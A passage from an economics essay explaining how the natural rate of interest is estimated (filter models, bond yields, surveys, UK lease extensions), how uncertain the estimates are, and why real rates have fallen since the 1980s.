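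In *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (1998), Stock and Watson calculated how often maximum likelihood misses drift in a trend. They measured drift by λ, the size of the permanent shocks relative to the temporary ones, multiplied by the number of observations. When λ was 6, one form of maximum likelihood estimated exactly zero drift in 56% of simulated samples and another did so in 28%, although the trend drifted in every sample. Laubach and Williams's eventual estimate for trend growth, a ratio of 0.039 over 160 quarters, corresponds to a λ of about 6, so their estimates of zero drift were poor evidence of a constant trend.

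Stock and Watson's alternative estimates the drift from a test for a break in the average of the series at an unknown date. The test gives a larger number when the trend moves more. They simulated many samples for each value of λ and recorded the median test result. The estimate is the λ whose median matches the test result for the real data. It is called "median unbiased" because it is about as likely to be too high as too low. This method wrongly gives zero less often than maximum likelihood, but it still does so in 19% of samples when λ is 6. For US GDP per head, maximum likelihood implied that trend growth had slowed by at most 0.2 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s, while the largest median-unbiased estimate was 0.9 points.

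Laubach and Williams needed two such estimates, one for trend growth and one for z, which is why they estimate the model in three stages:

1. They leave out interest rates, assume that trend growth is constant, and make a preliminary estimate of potential output. A test for a break in its growth gives the ratio of trend-growth shocks to shocks to the level of potential output.
2. They bring interest rates back, let trend growth drift at the rate from stage 1, and hold z constant. A test for a permanent shift in the output equation gives the corresponding ratio for z.
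3. They fix both ratios, estimate everything else by maximum likelihood, and run the filter.

The ratios from the first two stages largely determine how much the estimated natural rate can vary. The 2001 estimate of the ratio for z was 0.071, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.117. With the ratio at the bottom of that interval, the estimated natural rate stayed between 2.6% and 3.8% from 1961 to 2000, while at the top it ranged from 0.4% to 4.9%. The model fitted the data almost equally well in both cases. Buncic's *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (2020) argued that an error in stage 2 had exaggerated the drift in z, and Holston and colleagues changed some of the stage 2 equations in 2023.

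### Changes for the pandemic

The filter assumes that shocks follow a bell curve of constant width and that one quarter's shock doesn't help predict the next. GDP in 2020 violated both assumptions. Economists usually treat a shock of more than two standard deviations as an outlier, and the US output shock in the second quarter of 2020 was 9 to 10 times that threshold. The shock partly reversed in the next quarter. The unmodified filter attributed some of these movements to changes in trend growth and z, so the estimated natural rate swung wildly.

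Holston and colleagues made two changes. First, they let the temporary shocks to output and inflation be larger during the pandemic, by a factor estimated separately for each year. For the United States, the factor was 9.0 from the second quarter to the end of 2020, 1.8 in 2021 and 1.7 in 2022. The larger these shocks are assumed to be, the less a surprise in the data moves the estimate of the natural rate. If the demand shocks in the table above were nine times as large, a 1% GDP surprise would move the estimate by less than 0.01 points instead of 0.3. This is close to ignoring the data for 2020, but economists don't have to choose a date to start using the data again.

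They also allowed lockdowns to lower potential output temporarily. They measured lockdowns with the Oxford stringency index, which scores government restrictions from 0 to 100. In the US estimates, each point lowers potential output by 0.085%, so an index of 60 lowers it by about 5%. The index ended in 2022, and they assume that the effect of lockdowns faded to zero by the end of 2024. With both changes, the estimated US natural rate was 0.8% for 2022, compared with 0.9% for 2019.

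Expectations about distant growth affect the model's estimate of the natural rate only if they already affect spending or prices. For example, if people spent more today because they expected an AI boom in 2035, output would exceed the model's prediction and the estimate would slowly rise.

### Statistical models with changing coefficients

Thomas Lubik and Christian Matthes of the Richmond Fed use far less economic theory. Their model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict GDP growth, inflation and the real short rate from recent values of all three. The coefficients can change over time to capture structural shifts in the economy and changes in volatility, according to a 2023 Richmond Fed brief. Lubik and Matthes's estimate of the natural rate is the model's forecast of the real rate five years ahead.

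This method assumes that the central bank will have returned the real rate to its natural level within five years. It needs no estimate of potential output and no link between growth and interest rates. The assumption is reasonable when policy errors are short. But if a central bank kept rates too low for a decade, the forecasts would gradually adapt to low rates, and the estimated natural rate would fall.

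A related approach at the New York Fed is to look for slow trends that interest rates and inflation share. *The Post-Pandemic Global R* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, applies such a model to short-term yields, long-term yields and inflation in several countries. It finds that the global natural rate has risen since the pandemic but is still well below its level before the 1990s. The model assumes that countries have a common trend, so it can't attribute much to purely national causes.

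In an earlier post on Liberty Street Economics, the bank's researchers used several of their models to estimate how the long-run natural rate changed between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2023. The trend model showed a fall of slightly more than 10 basis points, and a version that also used consumption growth showed a fall of 20. A structural model showed a rise of almost 50.

### Structural models and Cúrdia's medium-run rate

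In a structural model, economists specify how households, firms and the central bank behave, and estimate these relationships together. They then calculate the short-run natural rate from the model. In the simplest version, a central bank that kept the real interest rate equal to this natural rate would keep both output and inflation on target in every quarter.

Holston and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that such models usually assume that the growth rate of technology and people's impatience are fixed, and that only temporary shocks move the natural rate around a constant long-run level. Such a model is good at explaining why the natural rate fell in a recession, but it explains little of a forty-year decline unless someone adds a source of permanent change. Laubach and Williams also noted that estimates based on this definition depend heavily on the details of the model.

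Cúrdia's medium-run rate comes from a structural model estimated on inflation, growth and interest rates from 1987 to the end of 2025. It was about 1.5% in August 2026. The Fed's target for its policy rate was then 3.5% to 3.75% and inflation was about 3%, so the real policy rate was about 0.5% to 0.75%. On this measure, the Fed was stimulating the economy.

Fed officials' long-run estimates seem to imply the opposite. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that they put the policy rate perhaps half a point above neutral. Most of this disagreement comes from using different inflation rates. A neutral rate half a point below the current target is about 3.1% in nominal terms, or about 1.1% in real terms once inflation is back at the Fed's 2% goal. That is only 0.4 points below Cúrdia's figure. The remaining 1 point of the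 gap comes from subtracting today's 3% inflation from the policy rate instead of the 2% goal.

Cúrdia also tested how useful the measure would be for setting policy by simulating different policy-rate rules in the same model. If the Fed knew the true natural rate, responding to the short-run rate kept unemployment 0.2 points closer to its target, on average, than responding to the medium-run rate. But the Fed has only imperfect estimates, and those of the short-run rate are worse. When the simulations included these errors, the medium-run rule kept unemployment closer to its target by a little under 0.1 points, and the policy rate strayed 1.6 points from its long-run level instead of 2.1. Because the simulations assume that the model describes the economy correctly, they can't test whether 1.5% is right, though they can show that a steadier measure is easier to use.

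### Bond yields

Investors have a financial reason to think about interest rates in the 2030s, and bond-yield models try to infer the natural rate from their expectations. These models assume that investors expect the real short rate to settle at its natural level in the distant future, typically five to ten years ahead. The estimate is then the real forward rate for those years, minus the term premium and any liquidity premium. This method doesn't assume anything about how growth affects interest rates or how interest rates affect output. An expected boom could affect the estimate even before it changed anyone's spending.

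These estimates depend instead on how the premiums are measured. Before their 2026 paper, Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch built a model that uses only TIPS prices, so they don't have to estimate expected inflation, but they still have to remove the TIPS liquidity premium. The model by D'Amico, Kim and Wei, which produced the estimates of that premium in the first section, combines TIPS with ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation data.

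A less visible assumption is the level to which the short rate returns in the long run. If a model assumes that the real short rate always returns to 2% within a few years, its forecast for five to ten years ahead will always be close to 2%. When the real forward rate for that period rises from 3% to 4%, the model has to attribute nearly the whole increase to the premiums, even if investors have raised their estimate of the natural rate. Michael Bauer and Rudebusch removed this restriction by letting the long-run level drift, so their model can attribute the same rise in yields to a higher natural rate. Anyone looking for signs of transformative AI in bond yields needs a model that allows this, because a model with a fixed long-run level will treat almost any change in distant expectations as a change in risk.

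Some recent models combine bond yields with data on the economy. In *Estimating the natural rate of interest in a macro-finance yield curve model*, Brand, Goy and Lemke (2025) assume that the same natural rate closes the output gap and sets the long-run level of the yield curve. They estimate it jointly with expected inflation and risk premiums, and find that both kinds of data matter for the result. The assumption narrows the range of possible estimates, provided that the rate bond investors have in mind is the one that balances the economy.

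### Asking people

Several central banks survey market participants. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest and Long-Run Policy Rate* (Hartley, 2026) collects the answers for the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada. The Bank of England asks for the rate at which policy is "neither expansionary nor contractionary", and the Bank of Canada asks for the long-term neutral rate. The New York Fed and the European Central Bank ask only where the policy rate will be in the long run. To get a real rate, Hartley subtracts expected inflation or the 2% target from the answers.

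An earlier version, *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest*, argues that people who believe business cycles even out in the long run should expect the policy rate to end up at its natural level, so their forecasts of the policy rate can serve as estimates of the natural rate. This assumes that the central bank will eventually set the rate correctly. The method needs no model of growth, and its estimates contain no term premium because nobody is buying a bond. But respondents would also give a different number if they expected permanently high inflation or a politically compliant central bank. Hartley therefore describes the results as beliefs about the neutral rate, not as the natural rate itself.

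Survey estimates of the natural rate sometimes change surprisingly quickly. The median British estimate rose from 1.25% to 3.25% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the Bank of England raised its policy rate from 0.75% to 5.25%. Ageing or trend productivity could hardly have raised the natural rate by two percentage points in two years. Respondents may have learned from how well the economy withstood higher rates, or they may have let the current rate influence their idea of a normal one.

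In the United States, the survey median is almost the same as the median long-run projection of Fed officials, who have published their projections since 2012. The two usually differ by at most 0.13 percentage points and have never differed by more than 0.42. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some officials say they follow the surveys and market participants read the officials' projections.

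Surveys give nominal rates and most models give real ones, so it is easy to compare them incorrectly. The earlier version of Hartley's study compared a Canadian survey median of 2.75% with a Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate of 1.62%, and concluded that the model's estimate was about a point lower. The 2026 version adds 2% inflation to the model's estimate, which brings it to 3.62%, about a point higher than the survey median.

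### British lease extensions

Another method uses the prices of British flats. Many of these flats are leasehold, which means the buyer owns the flat for a fixed number of years before it goes back to the owner of the land. Leaseholders can extend the lease, typically by 90 years. Verónica Bäcker-Peral, Jonathon Hazell and Atif Mian compared the price changes of flats whose leases were extended with those of similar flats whose leases were not. The difference shows what people will pay today for the use of a flat many decades from now.

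If a flat is worth R a year in rent, a lease of T years is worth

R × (1 − e^(−yT)) / y

where y is the real interest rate, plus a risk premium for housing, minus the expected growth of rents. The rent cancels out when economists compare two leases on the same flat. If y is 3%, extending a lease from 70 years to 160 raises the price by 13%. If y is 2%, it raises the price by 27%. The observed increase therefore gives y, and since the extra years only begin after the existing lease ends, the current state of the business cycle should hardly affect it.

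To learn about the natural rate from y, economists have to assume values for the housing risk premium and the expected growth of rents. Rent growth is the harder problem. With an EIS of one, an extra point of expected economic growth adds a point to the real interest rate and, if rents grow with the economy, a point to rent growth, so y doesn't change. With an EIS of 0.7, y rises by only 0.4 points. Economists would therefore learn little about an expected boom from lease extensions. The price of an extension should respond more to a risk of extinction, which raises the interest rate without raising rents. If buyers took a 1% yearly risk into account, y would go from 2% to 3%, and the extension in the example would add 13% to the price of the flat instead of 27%.

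## How uncertain are the estimates, and why?

For the end of 2025, the St. Louis Fed's six measures of the US natural rate ranged from just under 1% to just over 3%. Part of that gap arises because the highest measure, the forward TIPS yield, still contains term and liquidity premiums, while the other five come from models. Kliesen suggests using the average of the six, which was 1.43%, because nobody knows which measure is right. Averaging can offset errors specific to one method, but not errors that several methods share. The two highest measures also pull the average up, since the other four are below it.

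This disagreement is actually smaller than the error band around some of the individual estimates.

### How wide the error bands are

A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error if the model behind it is right, and a 95% band extends about two standard errors in each direction. Holston and colleagues reported a US standard error of 1.57 points for the last quarter of 2022. Their estimate for that year was 0.8%, so the 95% band runs from about −2.3% to 3.9%. A band of the same width around the model's estimate for the end of 2025 would contain all six of the St. Louis Fed's measures.

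The New York Fed posts a new estimate every quarter without these bands, although its published code can calculate them, as Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026) note in *Unobservable no more*. They re-estimated the model with data up to early 2025 and got a standard error of 1.5, so two more years of data had hardly reduced the uncertainty. They also found that the gap between the real policy rate and the natural rate was almost never larger than the uncertainty, except in the 1970s, the early to mid-1980s and the pandemic. For most of the past sixty years, we can't tell from the model whether the Fed was stimulating the economy or restraining it.

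Estimates based on bond yields have narrower uncertainty bands, but the bands are still wide. Guillaume Roussellet's *A Window into Bond Investors' Uncertainty About R‑Star* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) estimates how precisely investors can know the natural rate, which is the trend in the nominal interest rate minus the trend in inflation. In the model, investors see the short-term interest rate, inflation and growth, but not how much of each is a lasting trend and how much is temporary. If the short rate is 5%, they must judge whether that is, say, a 2% trend plus a 3-point temporary rise. They price bonds on that judgement, so it can be inferred from yields.

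Using US data from 1961 to 2022, Roussellet found a 95% band of ±225 basis points for the interest-rate trend, ±125 for the inflation trend, and ±170 for the natural rate. If the errors in the two trends were unrelated, the natural rate's band would be about ±257. The narrower band implies that the errors have a correlation of about 0.66. When the interest-rate trend is overestimated, the inflation trend usually is too, so part of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

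The estimated natural rate stayed between 0% and 2.5% for six decades, a range narrower than the uncertainty band around any one quarter's estimate. The Laubach–Williams estimate has been inside that band since the 1970s. The two methods often give different numbers, but the difference is too small to show that either is wrong.

Roussellet then recalculated each quarter's estimate using all the data up to 2022, and the band shrank only to ±130 basis points. Holston and colleagues' model gives a similar result. Its US standard error is 1.57 for the last quarter and averages 1.14 over the whole sample, where the estimates for most quarters also use later data. In both models, later data reduce the error by only about 25%.

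### Where the error comes from

An estimate can be wrong because the model's coefficients are wrong, because the filter estimates the hidden quantities inaccurately even with the right coefficients, because statisticians later revise the data, or because the model misdescribes the economy. The usual uncertainty bands account for only the first two sources of error.

Economists separate parameter uncertainty from filter uncertainty by simulation. They draw many sets of coefficients from the range that the data allow and run the filter with each set. The variation in the resulting estimates is the parameter uncertainty. Each run also has its own margin of error, which would remain even if the coefficients were exactly right. The average of these margins is the filter uncertainty. In Fiorentini and colleagues' results, filter uncertainty is much larger than parameter uncertainty. Collecting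 more data won't remove it, because every new quarter adds new hidden values to estimate.

The filter's estimate of z, the "other factor", has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 for trend growth. If the two errors are independent, z accounts for nearly four-fifths of the error variance in the natural rate.

Even the simulated bands are too narrow, because every draw uses the same fixed ratios for the drift in trend growth and z, and those ratios are very uncertain.

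The bands also leave out the choice of model, which Holston and colleagues tested by changing one assumption at a time:

- Replacing GDP with the average of GDP and gross domestic income, which measures the same output from the income side, lowered the US natural rate by about half a point in 2020–22.
- Dropping the adjustment for lockdowns lowered it by half a point at the end of 2022.
- Using the Congressional Budget Office's figures for potential output, instead of estimating potential output within the model, made the natural rate substantially negative in the decade before the pandemic.

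Holston and colleagues concluded from these tests that the natural rate was still low after the pandemic, since every alternative gave a lower figure than their main estimate. But if the US natural rate had been well below zero for a decade, the Fed's policy would have been much less stimulating than it seemed.

The estimates also depend on when the data start. When Buncic (2019), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, started the US sample in 1967 or 1972 instead of 1961, the estimates for the most recent years became negative.

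### Why output and inflation reveal so little

The model estimates the natural rate from how output responds to interest rates, and potential output from how inflation responds to the output gap. Both responses are weak. In estimates that Fiorentini and colleagues collected from twelve US studies, a one-point gap between the real rate and the natural rate changes output by 0.04% to 0.18% a quarter, and a 1% output gap changes inflation by 0.015 to 0.26 points.

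If output didn't respond to interest rates, any value of z would fit the data equally well. If instead inflation didn't respond to the output gap, z would still affect output, but nobody could distinguish a change in z from a change in potential output.

Holston and colleagues' US coefficients show how this happens. Two economies, A and B, could have the same GDP and the same real interest rate. In A, the real rate equals the natural rate and output is at its potential. In B, the natural rate is one percentage point higher and potential output is 1.2% lower. The real rate in B is therefore one percentage point below the natural rate, which pushes output 1.2% above potential, to the same level as in A. We can't tell the two apart from GDP data, however many years of it we have.

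Only inflation can distinguish A from B. In B, the output gap adds 0.073 × 1.2, or about 0.09 points, to inflation each quarter. After ten years, inflation would be about 2 points higher in B than in A. But ordinary shocks typically move inflation by about 3 points over ten years, so the difference could easily be chance. It would take about 75 years for the difference to reach two standard errors, even if the natural rate stayed the same and economists knew every coefficient exactly.

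Engineers call a system like this unobservable, a term Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960. Even someone who knew all the coefficients, and every shock after the start, couldn't work out its hidden values. The US economy isn't quite in that position, because both responses are above zero, but the error grows quickly as either one approaches zero. Statistically significant coefficients don't solve this problem, because a response can be precisely estimated and still be too small to reveal much about the natural rate.

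Holston and colleagues' estimates for three economies fit this explanation.

| Economy | Fall in output per quarter if the real rate is 1 point too high (%) | Rise in inflation per quarter from a 1% output gap (points) | Standard error of the natural rate, end of 2022 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.079 | 0.073 | 1.57 |
| Canada | 0.077 | 0.049 | 1.86 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.088 | 3.81 |

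Output in the euro area responds about half as much to interest rates as in the United States, and the standard error is more than twice as large. The resulting 95% band is about ±7.5 points, so the euro-area estimate of 0.7% for 2022 provides very little information. In the 2016 version of the model, the output response in Britain was only 0.009. Holston and colleagues have since dropped Britain.

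Fiorentini and colleagues propose adding the assumption that the gap between the real policy rate and the natural rate tends to close over time. They argue that it's hard to imagine the Fed letting the two drift apart forever. In their estimates, the gap shrinks by about 8% a quarter, so half of it disappears in roughly two years. The assumption reduces the standard error from 1.5 to 0.96 and barely changes the central estimates.

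But the added precision comes from the assumption, not from the data on output or inflation. The revised model fits those data almost exactly as well as the original does, so we can't tell from them whether the assumption is true. The assumption turns the Fed's own interest rate into evidence about the natural rate. An earlier version, *The rise and fall of the natural interest rate*, went further and estimated the natural rate from the slow trend in the observed interest rate.

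The same researchers also tried to explain z with two measurable variables, the extra yield on risky corporate bonds and the share of the population aged 20 to 39. Both had the expected effects, but the resulting natural rate varied almost as much as the real interest rate. They concluded that trend growth may already reflect ageing and attitudes to risk, so adding them again only confuses the estimate.

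### Buncic's critique of the "other factor"

The original three-stage method may also have overestimated the drift in z because of how its second stage tests for drift. The test works only if the second-stage equation matches the full model in every way except that z is constant. Buncic showed that the equation in the 2016 version differed in other ways. It used one past quarter of trend growth instead of two, added a constant, and put no restriction on the size of growth's effect on output, although the full model ties that effect to the effect of interest rates. Some of the influence of trend growth therefore ended up in the part of the equation used to test for drift in z.

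Buncic also objects to how Holston and colleagues ran the test. In Stock and Watson's method, economists first remove the predictable movements from the series and then look for a break in what remains. Holston and colleagues estimated the break and the predictable movements together. When Buncic applied both versions to Stock and Watson's own data on US growth, the original gave test values between 0 and about 3, and Holston and colleagues' version gave values of 7 to 8, which imply more drift.

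To see how much this mattered, Buncic simulated data from an economy in which z never changes and applied the original procedure to them. In 45.7% of one set of simulations, the procedure estimated more drift than it had in the real data. It could therefore have produced its US result even if z had been constant.

Correcting both problems raised the US natural rate for the end of 2019 from about 0.5% to 1.5%, and the euro-area rate from 0.2% to 1.0%. The British and Canadian rates rose by less than half a percentage point. Outside the United States, the corrected estimate of drift in z was exactly zero, which would mean that changes in trend growth explain all of the decline in the natural rate there.

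Buncic also doubts the trend-growth estimates, because the collapse of GDP in 2008–09 pulled them down for years afterwards. Holston and colleagues' estimate of trend growth fell by 0.7 percentage points between 2007 and 2019, but median growth in the expansion that began in 2009 was only about a quarter of a point lower than in the expansion before the crisis.

Holston and colleagues defended the added constant, arguing that omitting it would force z to average zero, which the model doesn't require. Buncic then added a constant to the corrected equation and found that it barely improved the fit in any of the four economies. In their 2023 paper, Holston and colleagues made the assumptions consistent across stages, described the changes as minor and technical, and listed two of Buncic's papers in their references. Their new drift ratio for the United States, 0.021, lies between the original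 0.040 and Buncic's corrected 0.013, and their new estimate for 2019, 0.9%, also lies between the two earlier estimates. The 2023 model includes pandemic data and other changes, so the corrections may explain only part of the shift.

Buncic's estimates of zero don't prove that z is constant, because the median-unbiased method often gives zero for a series that does drift. Buncic's corrected US ratio also depended heavily on the sample, rising from 0.0008 with data ending in early 2017 to 0.013 with data ending in late 2019. The critique shows that the original evidence for a large fall in z was weak, but the data contain too little information to show that z didn't fall.

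### Real-time estimates and later ones

The New York Fed publishes two series for each model. The real-time series gives each quarter's estimate as it stood at the time. The current series gives estimates for the whole history, recalculated with the latest data. The two can differ because statisticians have revised GDP, because the coefficients have changed, or because an apparent boom turned out to be temporary. When GDP is 1% higher or lower than expected, the US estimate moves by about 0.3 points, so a half-percent revision to one quarter's GDP would move it by about 0.15 points.

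Comparing figures from the two series can give the wrong answer. In Liberty Street Economics, Cho and Williams likened it to comparing apples and oranges. The New York Fed had also stopped publishing estimates during the pandemic, which left a gap in the real-time record. Cho and Williams built a continuous record by running the models on the data available at each date. According to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*, their real-time Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate was about 0.75% in 2024, a quarter of a point higher than in 2019. The Laubach–Williams estimate rose by half a point.

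The real-time estimate for 2019 was therefore about 0.5%, while the 2023 paper put the 2019 rate at 0.9%. Comparing the real-time estimates for 2019 and 2024 shows a rise in the natural rate, but comparing the real-time estimate for 2024 with the 2023 paper's estimate for 2019 shows a slight fall.

Estimates of how the long-run rate has changed are uncertain, as are estimates of its level. A model that is always half a point too low still measures changes correctly, but the New York Fed's other models gave conflicting results on whether the rate rose or fell between 2019 and 2023.

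Revisions can also change how economists judge past policy. In Roussellet's model, investors in the calm decades before 2008 overestimated the natural rate, compared with what the full data later implied, so the Fed's policy was tighter than they thought at the time.

### How central banks influence the estimates

Holston and colleagues' model takes the interest rate set by the Fed as an input and has no equation for how the Fed chooses it. Suppose the Fed raises the real rate by one point and keeps it there, while output and inflation continue as before. The model predicts that output will gradually fall by about 1.2%. Because output doesn't fall, the filter raises the estimated natural rate quarter by quarter until it is about a point higher.

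This conclusion is right if interest rates still affect the economy as strongly as the model assumes. If their effect has weakened, for example because more borrowers have fixed-rate mortgages, the same data would push the estimate up even if the natural rate had not risen. Buncic argues that changes in the policy rate pass mechanically into the estimates, so economists can't use the estimates to tell whether the natural rate drives policy or policy drives the natural rate. The extra assumption that Fiorentini and colleagues propose makes the estimates depend even more on the policy rate, so years of low policy rates would pull their estimate down, as they do in Lubik and Matthes's model.

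The central bank and investors can also reinforce each other's mistaken beliefs about the natural rate. *The Market-Perceived Natural Rate of Interest* (Chortareas, Kaykhusraw and Siklos, 2026) describes a model by Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler in which each side underestimates how much its own decisions influence the other's view of that rate. If the central bank cuts rates too far, investors may conclude that the natural rate has fallen and accept lower bond yields. The central bank may then treat the lower yields as independent evidence for the same conclusion. Both can end up believing in a natural rate that has little to do with growth or saving.

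Chortareas and colleagues also ran the Holston–Laubach–Williams model on professional forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates for 1982–2019, instead of actual data. The natural rate implied by the forecasts was persistently above central-bank estimates before the 2008 crisis and below them afterwards. Past inflation and past policy rates explained most of the implied rate's movements. This is consistent with forecasters learning from the Fed, but it's weak evidence because two of the model's three inputs are forecasts of inflation and short-term rates.

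Fed officials seem to learn from the estimates. In the St. Louis Fed's comparison, their median projection tends to move towards the average of the other measures after a delay. But Fed Governor Christopher Waller said in 2024 that "we always need to be humble in citing a numerical value for r\*".

### What the bands mean for expected growth

In the Euler equation, one extra point of expected growth adds γ points to the real rate, so dividing an error in the natural rate by γ gives the corresponding error in expected growth. Roussellet's ±1.7 points corresponds to ±0.85 points of expected growth if γ = 2, and ±1.7 points if γ = 1.

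| 95% band | Natural rate (± points) | Expected growth if γ = 1 (± points) | Expected growth if γ = 2 (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussellet, with hindsight | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Roussellet, in real time | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Fiorentini and colleagues, with the added assumption | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Holston and colleagues, end of 2022 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The conversion assumes that economists know impatience, precautionary saving and the risk of death exactly, so the true uncertainty about growth is larger. Even without that extra uncertainty, if γ = 1 and the central forecast is 1.8% growth a year (the model's US trend in 2022), Roussellet's real-time band would be consistent with anything from near-stagnation at 0.1% to a boom at 3.5%.

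## What explains the fall in real rates since the 1980s?

Economists can be fairly sure that the natural rate fell, even though they can't estimate its level to within a couple of points. In a comment published with Rachel's paper, Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed estimated the common trend in real interest rates across eighteen advanced economies. It dropped by about 3.5 percentage points between 1990 and 2019. In his model, the probability that it fell at all is above 97.5%, but the size of the fall is much less certain, with a 95% band from about 2.5 to about 5 points.

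Bond yields fell further than the natural rate did. In *Are Low Real Interest Rates Here to Stay?*, Rachel and Smith (2017) estimated that the world's ten-year real rate had fallen 4.5 points since the 1980s. In the chapter on the natural rate in the IMF's April 2023 *World Economic Outlook*, Barrett, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that American real rates fell by about 5 points over four decades, while the natural rate fell by little more than 2 points in most of the advanced economies they studied. They think the difference probably reflects the early 1980s, when central banks held real rates far above the natural rate to bring down inflation. For the same reason, Rachel and Smith measure the fall from the 1980s average rather than from the peak of around 6%.

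Any explanation has to work across many countries, because Del Negro's estimates of national trends differed widely before the 1980s but have been nearly identical since about 1990. It also has to account for why world saving and investment stayed at about the same share of GDP while the rate fell. If the only change had been that people wanted to save more, investment would have risen. So firms and governments probably wanted to invest less as well, unless saving or investment hardly responds to interest rates.

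### Slower growth

Slower expected growth lowers the real rate because people save more and firms invest less. The IMF's five-year-ahead forecasts of growth in advanced economies fell from about 3% a year in the early 1990s to about 1.6%. Part of that decline reflects slower population growth, but Rachel calculates that expected growth per person also fell, from 2.3% to 1.3%. With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about one, that would lower the real rate by roughly one percentage point.

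Rachel's own estimate is larger, partly because he starts in 1970. His model solves for the interest rate at which the wealth that households want to hold equals the value of the assets that firms and governments issue, which are physical capital, claims on profits, and government bonds. It puts the natural rate in the advanced economies at 5.3% in 1970 and at zero around 2050, with most of the fall already complete. Slower productivity growth accounts for 2.15 points of the fall. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to the United States and attributes 1.03 points of the 2.47-point fall between 1965 and 2024 to slower productivity growth.

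Adrien Auclert, who also commented on Rachel's paper, attributes much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whose income slows down. In Rachel's model, productivity growth halves from 2.8% to 1.4% a year, and every worker gets smaller pay rises. A worker whose pay would have tripled over a forty-year career gets a rise of about three-quarters instead, and so saves more. Auclert and colleagues assume that pay still rises just as steeply over each person's career, and that slower productivity growth only means each generation's starting pay exceeds the previous generation's by less, so nobody has a new reason to save. Economists who put national growth directly into the Euler equation implicitly make Rachel's assumption. Auclert thinks future research still has to settle which assumption is right.

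Rachel and Smith raise a different problem, which is timing. World growth averaged 3 to 4% a year for decades before the 2008 crisis, so it can't explain much of a fall that was well under way by then. They give growth no role before the crisis and about one point after it. That figure is the midpoint of a range:

- Slower growth of the labour force, by half a point a year, takes between 0 and 0.5 points off the rate, because economists don't agree on whether population growth affects it.
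- Slower productivity growth at the technological frontier, also by half a point a year, takes off between 0.5 and 1 point, for an EIS between 1 and 0.5.

As rich countries slowed, world growth held up because China and other poorer countries were catching up. Whether that should have kept up interest rates in the rich countries depends on where the new income went. Barrett and colleagues estimated a model with two regions, the United States and everyone else, and found that growth abroad supported the American natural rate. But other forces pulled it back down, and they suspect these were largely savings from the same fast-growing countries flowing into American bonds.

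### Ageing and longer lives

In the early 1970s, a worker could expect five to nine years of retirement. The figure is now nearly twenty, because people live longer and retire at about the same age. People therefore need more savings, and smaller generations reduce investment. Barrett and colleagues found that ageing lowered the natural rate in all eight economies they modelled, most of all in China, Japan and Germany.

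Estimates of how much demographic change lowered real rates vary by a factor of three. Rachel and Smith get 0.9 percentage points from a simple comparison between countries. Where the share of people outside working age is one point lower, national saving tends to be half a point of GDP higher. Worldwide, that share fell from about 50% to 42% in thirty years, mostly because there were fewer children, which implies that desired saving rose by about 4% of GDP. In their framework, each extra 1% of GDP in desired saving lowers the real rate by a little under a quarter of a point. Auclert and colleagues get 1.1 points for the United States, and Rachel gets 2.75 for the advanced economies.

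Ageing could push rates back up as the large post-war generations retire and spend their savings. Rachel and Smith expected about half of ageing's downward effect on rates to reverse over the following twenty years, but Auclert and colleagues expect ageing to keep pushing up the demand for assets until 2100.

Rachel and Smith count the flow of new saving each year, while Auclert and colleagues count the stock of wealth that people want to hold. In a steadily growing economy, wealth stays at a constant multiple of GDP if yearly saving, as a share of GDP, equals the growth rate times that multiple. Rachel's 1970 economy grows at 3.9% a year and has wealth worth 3.2 years of GDP, which requires net saving of about 12.5% of GDP. His 2050 economy grows at 1.4% and has wealth worth 6.2 years of GDP, which requires only about 8.7%. An ageing country can therefore save less each year and still want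 to hold far more wealth relative to GDP. Pensioners who are slowly spending their savings still hold a lot of wealth.

Rachel's estimate of 2.75 points is probably too high. To keep the mathematics manageable, his model assumes that every worker has the same chance of retiring each year and every retired person has the same chance of dying. Auclert calls this the "double heart attack" model. Some people in it retire in their twenties, and others are still working at 200. When life expectancy rises, the growing number of people over 120 accumulate enormous wealth. The model matches wealth by age group in 1970 reasonably well, so the problem is mostly its response to longer lives. Auclert thinks the effect would be much smaller in a version where people also save to leave bequests.

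Models that follow people year by year avoid this problem but can still give very low rates. In 2019, Gauti Eggertsson, Neil Mehrotra and Jacob Robbins published one for the United States that put the natural rate between −1.5% and −2%. That is well below most estimates in the previous section, including Holston and colleagues' 0.9% for the same year.

### Inequality

The richest fifth of Americans save a larger share of their income than everyone else, and their share of national income has risen by about 7 percentage points since the 1980s. Rachel and Smith combined this with survey evidence on how much each income group saves, and concluded that desired saving had risen by about 2% of GDP, enough to lower the real rate by 0.45 points. More elaborate models produce larger estimates. Platzer and Peruffo (2022), in *Secular Drivers of the Natural Rate of Interest in the United States*, attribute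 0.70 points of a 2.2-point fall to inequality, and Auclert and colleagues attribute 0.92 points of a 2.47-point fall.

Some economists think inequality mattered more than ageing. In *What explains the decline in r\*?*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2022) used American household surveys from 1950 to 2019 to show that high earners in each generation saved a much larger share of their income than others of the same age. The distribution of income within generations could therefore greatly affect total saving, regardless of ageing. For the United States, Barrett and colleagues agree that inequality had the larger effect. Auclert and colleagues, who also include Straub, put ageing slightly ahead, at 1.10 points against 0.92. I would not read much into the ranking, since either effect could easily be a few tenths of a point larger or smaller.

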